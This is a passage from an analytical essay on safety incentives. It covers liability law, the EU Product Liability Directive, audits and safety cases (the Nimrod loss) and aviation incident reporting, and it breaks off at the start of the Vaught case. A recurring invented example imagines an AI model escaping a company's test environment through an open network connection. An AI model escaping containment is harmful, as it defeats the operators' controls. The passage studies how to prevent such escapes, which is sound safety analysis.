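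Even imperfect courts could change the company's choice, because the redesign would be cheaper if the company still had more than a 45% chance of being held liable after doing the paperwork. Studies of real lawsuits would be needed to show whether the actual chance is that high. A legislature could also make matters worse by creating a safe harbour that required only the right documents, which would cut the chance of liability to zero.

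### When a company is better off not knowing

Liability can give a company a reason to look for hazards. Suppose the invented company thinks there is an even chance that its test computers have an outside connection. Without a connection, there is no risk. Under strict liability, doing nothing costs an average of $1.0 million a year and redesigning without inspecting first costs $1.05 million. A $0.1 million inspection would let the company redesign only if there is a connection, which brings the average down to $0.75 million. A company in this position will pay for inspections and should welcome an engineer's report.

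If courts judge care by documents, a report can have the opposite effect. If the engineer writes up the near miss and nobody closes the route, a victim's lawyer who obtains the record can show that the company knew. The company's chance of being held liable then rises from 20% to 60%, despite its other paperwork. Knowing and not fixing costs $0.3 million plus 60% of $2.0 million, or $1.5 million. Knowing and fixing costs $1.2 million, and not knowing costs $0.7 million. Once the record exists, redesigning is cheapest for the company, but it would have saved $0.5 million a year without the record.

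If a law barred the victim's lawyer from using the record, a company that knew about the flaw and left it alone would again pay $0.7 million. It would have no reason to fear the report, but also no financial reason to act on it, because paperwork would still be the cheapest choice. The law would also remove the pressure that made a company with a written record redesign. Supporters of protected reports therefore need something else to turn reports into design changes, such as a regulator's orders or the professional standards of the staff. People who want courts to see the records have to explain why companies would keep writing them.

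Polinsky and Shavell (2010) identify a similar problem with laws that make companies tell customers what they know about a product's dangers. In their model, each company can pay to find out how much harm its product does, and customers buy less of a product they believe is dangerous. When disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a company is hiding a bad result or never ran any tests, so the company loses fewer sales by staying silent than by publishing the bad result. A duty to disclose removes that option, which gives companies less reason to test.

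Another invented example shows why this reduces testing. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It will earn $10 million if customers know it is safe and $2 million if they know it is dangerous.

- With a duty to disclose, a company that hasn't tested earns $5 million, because customers assume an average level of danger. A company that tests earns an average of $6 million, since it can set a price that suits the result. Testing is therefore worth $1 million.
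- Without the duty, a silent company earns only $4 million, because customers know that some silent companies are hiding something. A company that tests earns $10 million after a good result and $4 million after a bad one, an average of $7 million. Testing is therefore worth $3 million.

If the tests cost $2 million, the company runs them only when it may hide the result.

The duty to disclose may still be worthwhile. Customers learn about more dangers from the companies that do test, but fewer companies test, so customers recognise fewer of the safe products as safe. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger, and found no simple condition that determines which. The result holds when companies aren't liable at all and also under negligence, because in the model companies take the care that courts demand and so never have to pay. Under strict liability the duty makes no difference.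 Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, and companies already have a reason to find out about harm they will have to pay for.

Applying the model to near-miss reports requires caution because it deals with disclosure to customers, not with documents that might reach a court. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a company chooses its level of care before it learns how harmful the product is, so the model leaves out the main benefit of safety reporting, which is using what is learned to improve a design. A government could avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure, but regulators know too little to specify every useful test. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

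### The EU Product Liability Directive

New European rules change several of these incentives for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software counted as a product. Under the new directive, software is a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

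An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is stricter than negligence, although it doesn't make a company pay for every harm that involves its product. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Courts applying this test should pay more attention to the software than to the file of risk assessments, which is closer to the case in which the invented company redesigns.

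The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and may have to compile documents for the purpose. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and should protect trade secrets and legal privilege. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

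Another presumption could matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify for this presumption. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These provisions reduce the advantage of not knowing about flaws. A company can't disclose a near-miss report that nobody wrote, so it still gains some advantage from keeping no records. But the claimant may be able to win without the report, and the company needs evidence to rebut a presumption. The company also can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the flaw, because the defence for undiscoverable defects is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A leading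 AI developer might still benefit from not running an experiment that nobody else could run.

Lawyers have already drawn practical conclusions from the disclosure rules. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises Irish life-science companies to make sure they can retrieve evidence about product safety and decision-making. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, summarised in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner said he expected some companies to hand over evidence before a case begins, to discourage hopeless claims. Good records help a company with a sound design, but neither the advice nor the prediction shows that a company with a poor design will improve it.

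According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order suppliers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence, even when they are not parties to the lawsuit, subject to protections for trade secrets. A company that reports a near miss to such an authority may therefore have to consider whether a claimant could later obtain the report.

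Companies sometimes hesitate to improve a product because the improvement could look like an admission that the old version was unsafe. Under the Directive, a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one or an update came out later. The update may still count as evidence alongside other facts, such as an internal report of the flaw. Leaving the flaw unfixed can also expose the manufacturer to liability. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

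A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments were late. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey published by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland in early November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished and 13 countries as having made no significant progress. Germany had published its act on 27 October, too late for the survey to count it. Outside the EU, the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, proposed in October that Britain also treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

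The Directive would not help most victims if a model escaped from the invented company's test environment. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, and damage to property or data. The rules exclude property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes, so a business whose servers the model damaged would get nothing under them. Someone who lost family photographs might qualify, but the company could avoid liability entirely by proving that it had never placed the model on the market or put it into service. Victims would then have to rely on other national laws. Italy introduced one in September 2026 that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

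The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. By late October, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

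## Rules and audits: the case for them and the charge that they displace engineering

Liability changes a company's choices only if someone could later sue it and collect, and most victims of the invented AI company could not. A government can instead set a rule in advance, such as a ban on testing new models on computers with an outside connection, and send inspectors to enforce it. Supporters think rules and audits make organisations deal with hazards they would otherwise neglect. Critics reply that organisations learn to produce whatever the inspector checks, and that this takes time their engineers could have spent on the design.

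### The case for compliance

An inspector can find the open connection even if no model has used it and nobody has grounds to sue. Rules also pass on the lessons of one firm's accident to firms that haven't had one. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military aircraft, Britain built up its workplace safety rules in this way until 1974. Each rule prescribed a particular remedy for a known danger, but regulators couldn't revise the rules as fast as technology changed.

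Rules can also influence a firm that is too poor for lawsuits to deter it. With only $10 million to lose, the invented company saves an average of $0.5 million a year by leaving the connection open. Suppose an inspector visits every year and has an even chance of noticing the connection. A fine of a little over $1 million would make the redesign cheaper than leaving the connection open, and the company could afford to pay it. The fine can be much smaller than the $50 million cost of an accident because the company is much more likely to be fined than to have an accident. If the managers are too careless to think about lawsuits, a regulator can get their attention by suspending their permission to run tests.

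When every firm must run the same test and file the result, customers, insurers and regulators can compare the firms. The rule also protects careful firms from rivals that would save money by skipping the test.

Inside a firm, a rule gives engineers a reason to refuse a manager's request. An engineer who is worried about the network has to argue that her judgement should outweigh the launch date. If a regulation forbids the test, she doesn't have to win that argument. Kroll and colleagues wanted organisations to agree in advance that certain concerds would be decisive, and a rule can make those concerns decisive even in an organisation that would never have agreed to this by itself. Such rules could also help safety staff. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice.

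Compliance work also preserves knowledge. The British Ministry of Defence lists staff turnover and poor corporate memory among its reasons for keeping structured records of safety decisions. A practitioner in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list debate among safety specialists about a New York Times opinion piece, described working on a three-year rail project with 50 people. People kept joining and leaving, and the safety file helped the team check that it had dealt with every hazard.

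### Audits, safety work and blame

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of auditing through British institutions in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors seldom have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they examine the systems an organisation uses to control it. To pass, the organisation creates things that auditors can examine, such as written objectives and records. Power thought audits could go wrong by having either no effect on the work or too much. The invented company might appoint a compliance officer to keep a register of risks that no engineer reads, leaving its tests unchanged. Or its engineers might start planning their tests around what the register can record.

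Safety regulators face the same difficulty. The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan spoke at *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session for the Australian workplace regulator Comcare. The host asked what evidence supports putting indirect pressure on front-line work by regulating management systems.

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, which is activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of their safety work instead. A firm can count its training sessions, for example, but not the injuries they prevented. Rae and Provan still see a use for some of this work, because without it an organisation couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough,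 and so couldn't carry on its business.

Their model has four kinds of safety work, which the blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists in order to attack. Social work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated work proves safety to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the working environment. Only physical work resembles a design change. In their ethnography, Provan and colleagues found that safety professionals concentrated on the other three kinds, faced organisational difficulties in doing physical work, and often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. An ethnography can show how this happens in the workplaces it covers, but not how common it is elsewhere.

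Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, studied why people in organisations choose activities that protect them. In *The Blame Game* (2011), which deals mainly with governments, he grouped the ways of avoiding blame into three strategies: managing the story, shifting responsibility to someone else, and choosing ways of operating that leave people less exposed to criticism, such as following a protocol instead of using judgement. If a model escaped from the invented company's computers, the company might manage the story by announcing the escape late on a Friday and stressing how quickly staff responded. Beforehand, it might have shifted responsibility by hiring a contractor to run the computers, or limited its exposure to criticism by telling staff to follow an industry checklist to the letter.

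Following the checklist gives the company a defence because it shifts the argument from whether the computers were safe, which is what the victims want to know, to whether staff carried out every step. That defence may be enough if a court judges care by documents. The Ministry of Defence includes the courts among its reasons for a written safety case, since common law gives written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. The same record can therefore help engineers manage a hazard and lawyers defend the organisation, and readers can't tell from its existence which purpose mattered more to the people who wrote it.

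A protocol can also be the safest way to work, and an employee who follows one usually deserves its protection, because she probably had no say in it. The company has a weaker claim to that protection because it chose the protocol, or at least could have gone beyond it.

### How compliance can displace design work

Documents are easier to check than designs. An auditor can confirm in a morning that the invented company has a signed checklist for each of its last forty tests. To find out whether a model could escape, the auditor would have to understand the network and try to breach it. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the companies' systems had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail. She asked how the regulators could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

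Staff spend their time on whatever the auditor checks. Suppose an audit requires a four-hour risk assessment for each of sixty components in the test environment. The assessments would take one engineer 240 hours, or six weeks, which might have been enough to rebuild the environment's isolation. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the extreme case as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. The company could pay a consultant to write the assessments instead, but the consultant would know less about the network.

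Certification makes a design more expensive to change. If an outside assessor has certified the test environment for a year, replacing the download server might require two months of reassessment, whereas adding a checklist item would leave the certificate valid. Boeing developed the 737 MAX partly to avoid a similar cost. According to Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, a team that analyses safety only after finishing the design may find a flaw that the organisation can't afford to fix. The team then writes an "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and explains why this is acceptable.

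A firm that has met a minimum requirement has little reason to look for something better. A manufacturer can pass the American bicycle-brake test mentioned earlier without finding out how the brakes work for a 250-pound rider. Tracy White, who works in a regulated industry, replied to Leveson that people used to detailed rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they completed the required tasks, without explaining why those tasks were sufficient for their project.

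People who have to prove that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. An analyst at the invented company who has to show that the test environment is isolated will collect the network diagram and the firewall settings. A colleague who has to get a file out of the same environment will look for a way out, and will probably try the download server within the hour.

How much harm these mechanisms do depends on the rule and the inspector. An inspector who tried to reach the internet from a test computer would be checking the design, and the company could pass only by blocking that access.

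### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators had used safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s. They extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, saw a safety case as the way for an operator to show itself that its activities were safe. He wanted operators to think about their own hazards instead of waiting for a regulator to write a rule about each one.

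Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, including the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft in service since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the broader causes and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

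He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay beside one of the fuel tanks, where a pipe carrying very hot air ignited it. The aircraft's makers had created the hazard in three stages, fitting the hot-air duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit that used it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. As the Military Aviation Authority points out, if the fuel did overflow in this way, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The valve and the duct had both worked as designed, so only someone who examined how the parts affected one another, as the safety case was supposed to ensure, would have seen the danger.

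The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The Review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted online, describes how each of them failed (Haddon-Cave, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't disclose the scale of this when it handed over the work. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports.

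The fire hazard from the hot-air duct (H73) was among those that BAE Systems had left open and unclassified. The ministry's team later classed it as "Tolerable". In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority lists the safety case's errors about the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

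| Subject | According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | Detection and suppression equipment reduced the danger | The bay had neither |
| Use of the hot-air duct | Only while starting the engines | Routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation of the duct | Kept the surface cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
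| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| Overflow during refuelling | Not identified as a hazard to the bay | Fuel had already escaped from the valve on earlier flights, and could run back along the fuselage and seep in |

Aircrew and mechanics could have corrected several of these entries from everyday experience. Nobody asked them because the people responsible already believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and thought they were only documenting this. The claim about fire protection may have been especially harmful, because a reader who believed it had less reason to worry about leaks or hot pipes. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

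Several mechanisms of displacement appear in this case. The authors were trying to confirm that the aircraft was safe, and the approvers checked that the task was complete instead of checking the aircraft. The arrangement also resembles Hood's strategy of shifting responsibility, since the manufacturer, the ministry and the adviser could each point to the others' part in the work. But the executive summary doesn't show that any of them planned it for that purpose. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and spending cuts at the ministry, which had set its logistics branch a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years.

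The Nimrod accident is better evidence that compliance work can give false reassurance than that it displaces engineering. The dangerous design was decades old when the ministry started asking for a safety case, and nobody has shown that engineers would have redesigned the duct if they hadn't been busy with the paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the accident, which puts the blame on how people did the compliance work rather than on the requirement to do it.

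Haddon-Cave therefore wanted to keep safety cases but change how people produce them. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them without outside contractors, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new approach to safety cases. But the problem persisted. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the Review, still calls them safety cases and acknowledges that they have too often been collections of evidence with no argument to connect it.

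### The dispute over safety cases

Leveson thinks the safety-case method itself is at fault. When she advised the American presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, many people were recommending safety cases for offshore drilling in the United States. She set out her objections in a working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), and later summarised them on the mailing list. A person who has to argue that a system is safe tends to notice supporting evidence, and a reviewer of the argument is prone to the same bias. Leveson therefore expects safety cases to work less well than prescriptive rules based on past experience.

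Leveson also doubts that regulators could cope with a safety-case system. Each company may choose its own form of argument, so a regulator needs experts in all of them. She reports that Norway had about 100 highly qualified staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. With so few inspectors, she expected an American safety-case system to end up without adequate oversight. She also wrote that some of the companies that favoured the idea seemed to hope it would free them from the hazard analysis that existing rules required. She based this on calls from officials, lawyers and engineers, so it is evidence only about some companies' motives.

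Peter Wilkinson worked on the British offshore system after Piper Alpha and was later the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he objects that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example. Mature systems guard against bias by having a well-qualified regulator challenge each safety case. He also denies that governments have to choose between prescriptive rules and safety cases, because Cullen recommended both, and Britain and Australia use both. Rules have the weakness that Leveson finds in safety cases, since they also assume that whoever follows them will be safe.

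Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about which industries to compare. Leveson points to civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which use prescriptive rules and have excellent records. Wilkinson answers that one organisation runs the submarines and has only a few types, whereas many companies run offshore installations that differ in design and equipment. The objection is fair, but it also means that another industry's good record can't show that safety cases work offshore. Wilkinson found no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates.

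Wilkinson's most direct evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the British regulations improved the identification and control of hazards, and reported that some organisations had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on the regulations' effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review dealt with perceived benefits, so it can't establish that safety cases prevented accidents. Leveson and Wilkinson accept that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and researchers can't easily separate the effect of a safety case from that of other changes at the same time.

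Some specialists take a position between the two. Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject the criticism that companies only ever produce them at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins). Rae told Leveson that a properly made safety case should be at least as good as prescriptive rules, because someone still has to decide whether a rule suits the system. But he wasn't convinced that any industry, except possibly the railways, made them properly all the time. He compared this to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, so that at some point its defenders have to stop calling it safe.

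Rae's comparison is a good test for both methods, because each depends on conditions that a new industry may not meet. Leveson's rules come from past accidents, and a company testing a new kind of AI model may face hazards that haven't caused one yet. Wilkinson's safety cases need regulators who understand the technology well enough to challenge its developers. For the invented company, a regulator could ban outside connections and check for them directly, and require a safety case for the dangers that no rule covers. Kelly warned that organisations usually recognise that writing such a case takes skill but overlook that criticising it does too. The company could have an engineer from another team criticise the case, giving her a day at the test computers to try to get a file out.

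## Does fear of punishment suppress reports?

An engineer may find a hazard because someone asked her to look for one, but most near misses come to light only if the person who caused or noticed them reports them. Reason, Marx and Dekker argue that fear of punishment keeps many of these people quiet. The best tests of this claim come from aviation, where some governments have changed what happens to people who report and then counted the reports.

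### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of the Danish aviation regulator, traces the first American reporting system to this crash.

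The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, started the programme in April 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA can also fine them or suspend their certificates. That August the FAA agreed that NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, would receive and analyse the reports instead. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out its current policy, the aim was to get more information by guaranteeing anonymity. A report goes through five steps.

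1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form and sends it to NASA. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA, and if it describes an accident, to the federal accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on it.
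3. Staff can use the strip to ask the reporter for more detail. They then stamp it with the date and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. They delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. NASA (2021) removes the names of companies too.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes its findings for the whole industry.

The FAA's rules bar it from using these reports to take action against anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. It may still hear about the same event from another source, such as a second pilot, and find that the reporter broke a rule. Even then, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she can use the stamped strip to prove that she reported within ten days of the violation, or of the day she knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent,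 and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her responsible for another violation in the previous five years.

These conditions roughly match those of a just culture, except that they exclude every accident, even when the person who caused it was blameless. NASA asks people not to send it accident reports. The waiver applies only to FAA penalties, so an airline that learns of the event in some other way can still discipline the pilot.

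The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. It is harder to establish how many reports would not have been filed without the protection, because there was no long period without it for comparison. Voluntary reports also give only a minimum count of incidents. From 1988 to 1994 the system received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, but this figure does not show how many overshoots went unreported. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a later programme for American air traffic controllers that produced far more voluntary reports than they had filed before, although NASA's system was already open to them. A promise of protection may therefore not be enough by itself to get people to report.

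### Denmark's change of law

In the 1990s, Danish pilots filed occurrence reports that had no protection from journalists or prosecutors. In 1997 the regulator had to disclose their contents under Denmark's freedom-of-information law, and according to Christensen, half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. Air traffic controllers reported very little. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more.

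Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. According to Denmark's paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), from August 2001 aviation staff had to report safety occurrences, the authorities could not disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use a report against the person who filed it. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), in SKYbrary's online aviation-safety encyclopedia, staff have to report within 72 hours, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the misuse of alcohol or drugs. An employer can still retrain a controller or remove her from duty if her competence is in doubt, as long as the purpose is not to punish her.

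The most quoted result is that Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, about 65 times as many. It comes from a guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, a panel of aviation-safety specialists. The figures came from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who ran incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. SKYbrary's article also relies on Nørbjerg, so the two accounts are not independent. The government's paper supports the size of the later figure, counting 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control.

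The 65-fold rise overstates the effect, because the new law also greatly widened what controllers had to report, adding departures from procedure and failures of radio, radar and data-processing equipment. The closest like-for-like comparison is for losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The same guide gives 15 of these before the change and 40 to 50 after it. Reporting of the events that controllers had most reason to fear therefore roughly tripled, which is still a large effect. Pilots, who had been filing reports all along, sent in over 75% more.

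Immunity was also only one of several changes. Controllers who failed to report risked a fine. If a pilot reported a conflict that a controller had caused, the law protected the controller only if she had reported it too, so keeping quiet was riskier than reporting whenever someone else had noticed. Naviair also held briefings about the new law, let controllers report from any computer, and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists who replied to each reporter. These measures could have increased reporting even if nobody had been afraid to report. The package as a whole worked, but we can't tell from the figures how much the immunity contributed.

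A case in the Netherlands comes closer to isolating the effect of fear. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and managed to stop. Prosecutors later charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reports that controllers filed 50% fewer incident reports afterwards. He attributes the figure to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. The head of the Dutch air traffic control agency told him that the agency was still suffering from the effects.

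Moxon's account doesn't mention the Dutch forms getting longer or reporters no longer receiving replies, so fear of prosecution is the most likely explanation for the Dutch fall. The Danish fall after 1997 supports the same explanation, although the Danish pilots may have feared press coverage as much as prosecution. Both halvings are round figures from organisations that wanted better legal protection for reporters, and neither account gives the monthly counts that would show whether reporting was already declining. Together, the two falls are still better evidence for the effect of fear than the well-known rise to 980.

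### Why a higher count can be good news

The number of reports an organisation receives is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose the invented AI company has 40 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, so it receives four reports. The next year it redesigns some of its test environments and promises not to punish honest mistakes. It now has 20 near misses and staff report 60% of them, so it receives 12 reports. A board that judged safety by the number of reports would see the count triple and conclude that the changes had failed, even though near misses had halved.

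*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, published by Amy Edmondson in 1996, reports a study of drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. Over six months, trained nurses looked for errors in patients' charts and asked staff about them, while Edmondson surveyed the staff about their teams and managers. The units whose staff rated their nurse managers most highly tended to have the highest error rates, although Edmondson had expected better-led units to make fewer errors.

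She suspected that staff in these units were more willing to talk about errors, rather than more likely to make them. As a check, a second researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results interviewed staff and observed the units. He found large differences between units in how openly people discussed mistakes, and the units he judged most open were generally those with the most recorded errors. In the closed units, nurses described managers who made them feel they were on trial.

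The study covered only eight units, and managers were not assigned to them at random. Units with sicker patients give more drugs, so they have more opportunities for error, and they may also attract better managers. The charts provided some evidence that didn't depend on staff reports, but the investigators still relied partly on staff to tell them about errors, so the study couldn't establish how many errors each unit made. It did show that a low count can occur because staff don't report errors, which makes any ranking of hospitals by reported errors doubtful.

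A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Danish private pilots reported 23 runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway when it should not be) in 2002. The regulator found from the reports that the incursions were concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. It ran a safety campaign that autumn, and reports rose to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign probably made pilots more likely to notice and report incursions at first, and later made incursions rarer. People across Danish aviation kept filing about 3,700 reports a year, which makes it less likely that the fall came from people no longer reporting. But most of those reports were about other kinds of event, and private pilots may have lost interest in reporting sooner than professionals.

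An independent count of incidents would settle such questions. Radar recordings show when two aircraft came too close whether or not the controller reports it, so an investigator could compare the recordings with the reports to calculate the share of incidents that controllers reported. Without such a comparison, people have to guess. Paul Wilson, a Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal, believed that more than ten air traffic incidents went unreported for each one reported. The invented AI company could make a better estimate by logging every outside connection from its test computers and checking how many of those connections anyone had reported.

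### Other reasons for silence

Fear is only one possible reason for a missing report. In Christensen's diagram, someone reports an event only if they recognise that it matters, know that the reporting system exists, see some value in using it, are not too afraid of the consequences and find the form easy enough to fill in. This would explain why removing fear can have little effect in one workplace and a large effect in another.

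In 1999 Charles Vincent and two colleagues published a survey of obstetricians and midwives in two British maternity units. The main reasons respondents gave for not reporting incidents were fear that junior staff would be blamed, a heavy workload, and a belief that the particular case didn't warrant a report, even when it was on the unit's list of events that staff had to report. Only the first reason involves punishment, and the fear was often for somebody else.

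Fear was even less prominent in a larger survey of 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australian hospitals, which Sue Evans and colleagues published in 2006. The most common barrier was a lack of feedback, which 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses agreed was a reason for not reporting. Nearly all of them knew their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% of the doctors knew how to get a form, compared with 88% of the nurses. Promising these doctors immunity would do little to increase reporting until they knew how to get one.

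Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than behaviour. Staff can more easily admit that a form takes too long than that they are afraid of a senior colleague, so surveys may understate fear. Surveys also ask about reporting in general, while fear probably matters most when a report would reveal the reporter's own mistake. A nurse who notices a faulty pump has little to be afraid of, but she may not bother to report it if her last three reports went unanswered. The maternity staff's reasons fit this distinction, but neither survey was designed to test it.

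The remedies work together. NASA returns a strip to the reporter, which confirms that the report arrived, and publishes findings, which show that somebody read it. In Denmark, an investigator contacted controllers when their report arrived and again when the analysis was complete. GAIN Working Group E lists this feedback among the lessons of the Danish reform.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

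Many American nurses regard the Vaught case as proof that honesty about an error can end in a criminal conviction. On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient about to have a scan. The computerised drug cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam, so typing "VE" did not bring it up. Vaught used an override that opened a much longer list, typed "VE" again and took the first drug that appeared, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died the next day.

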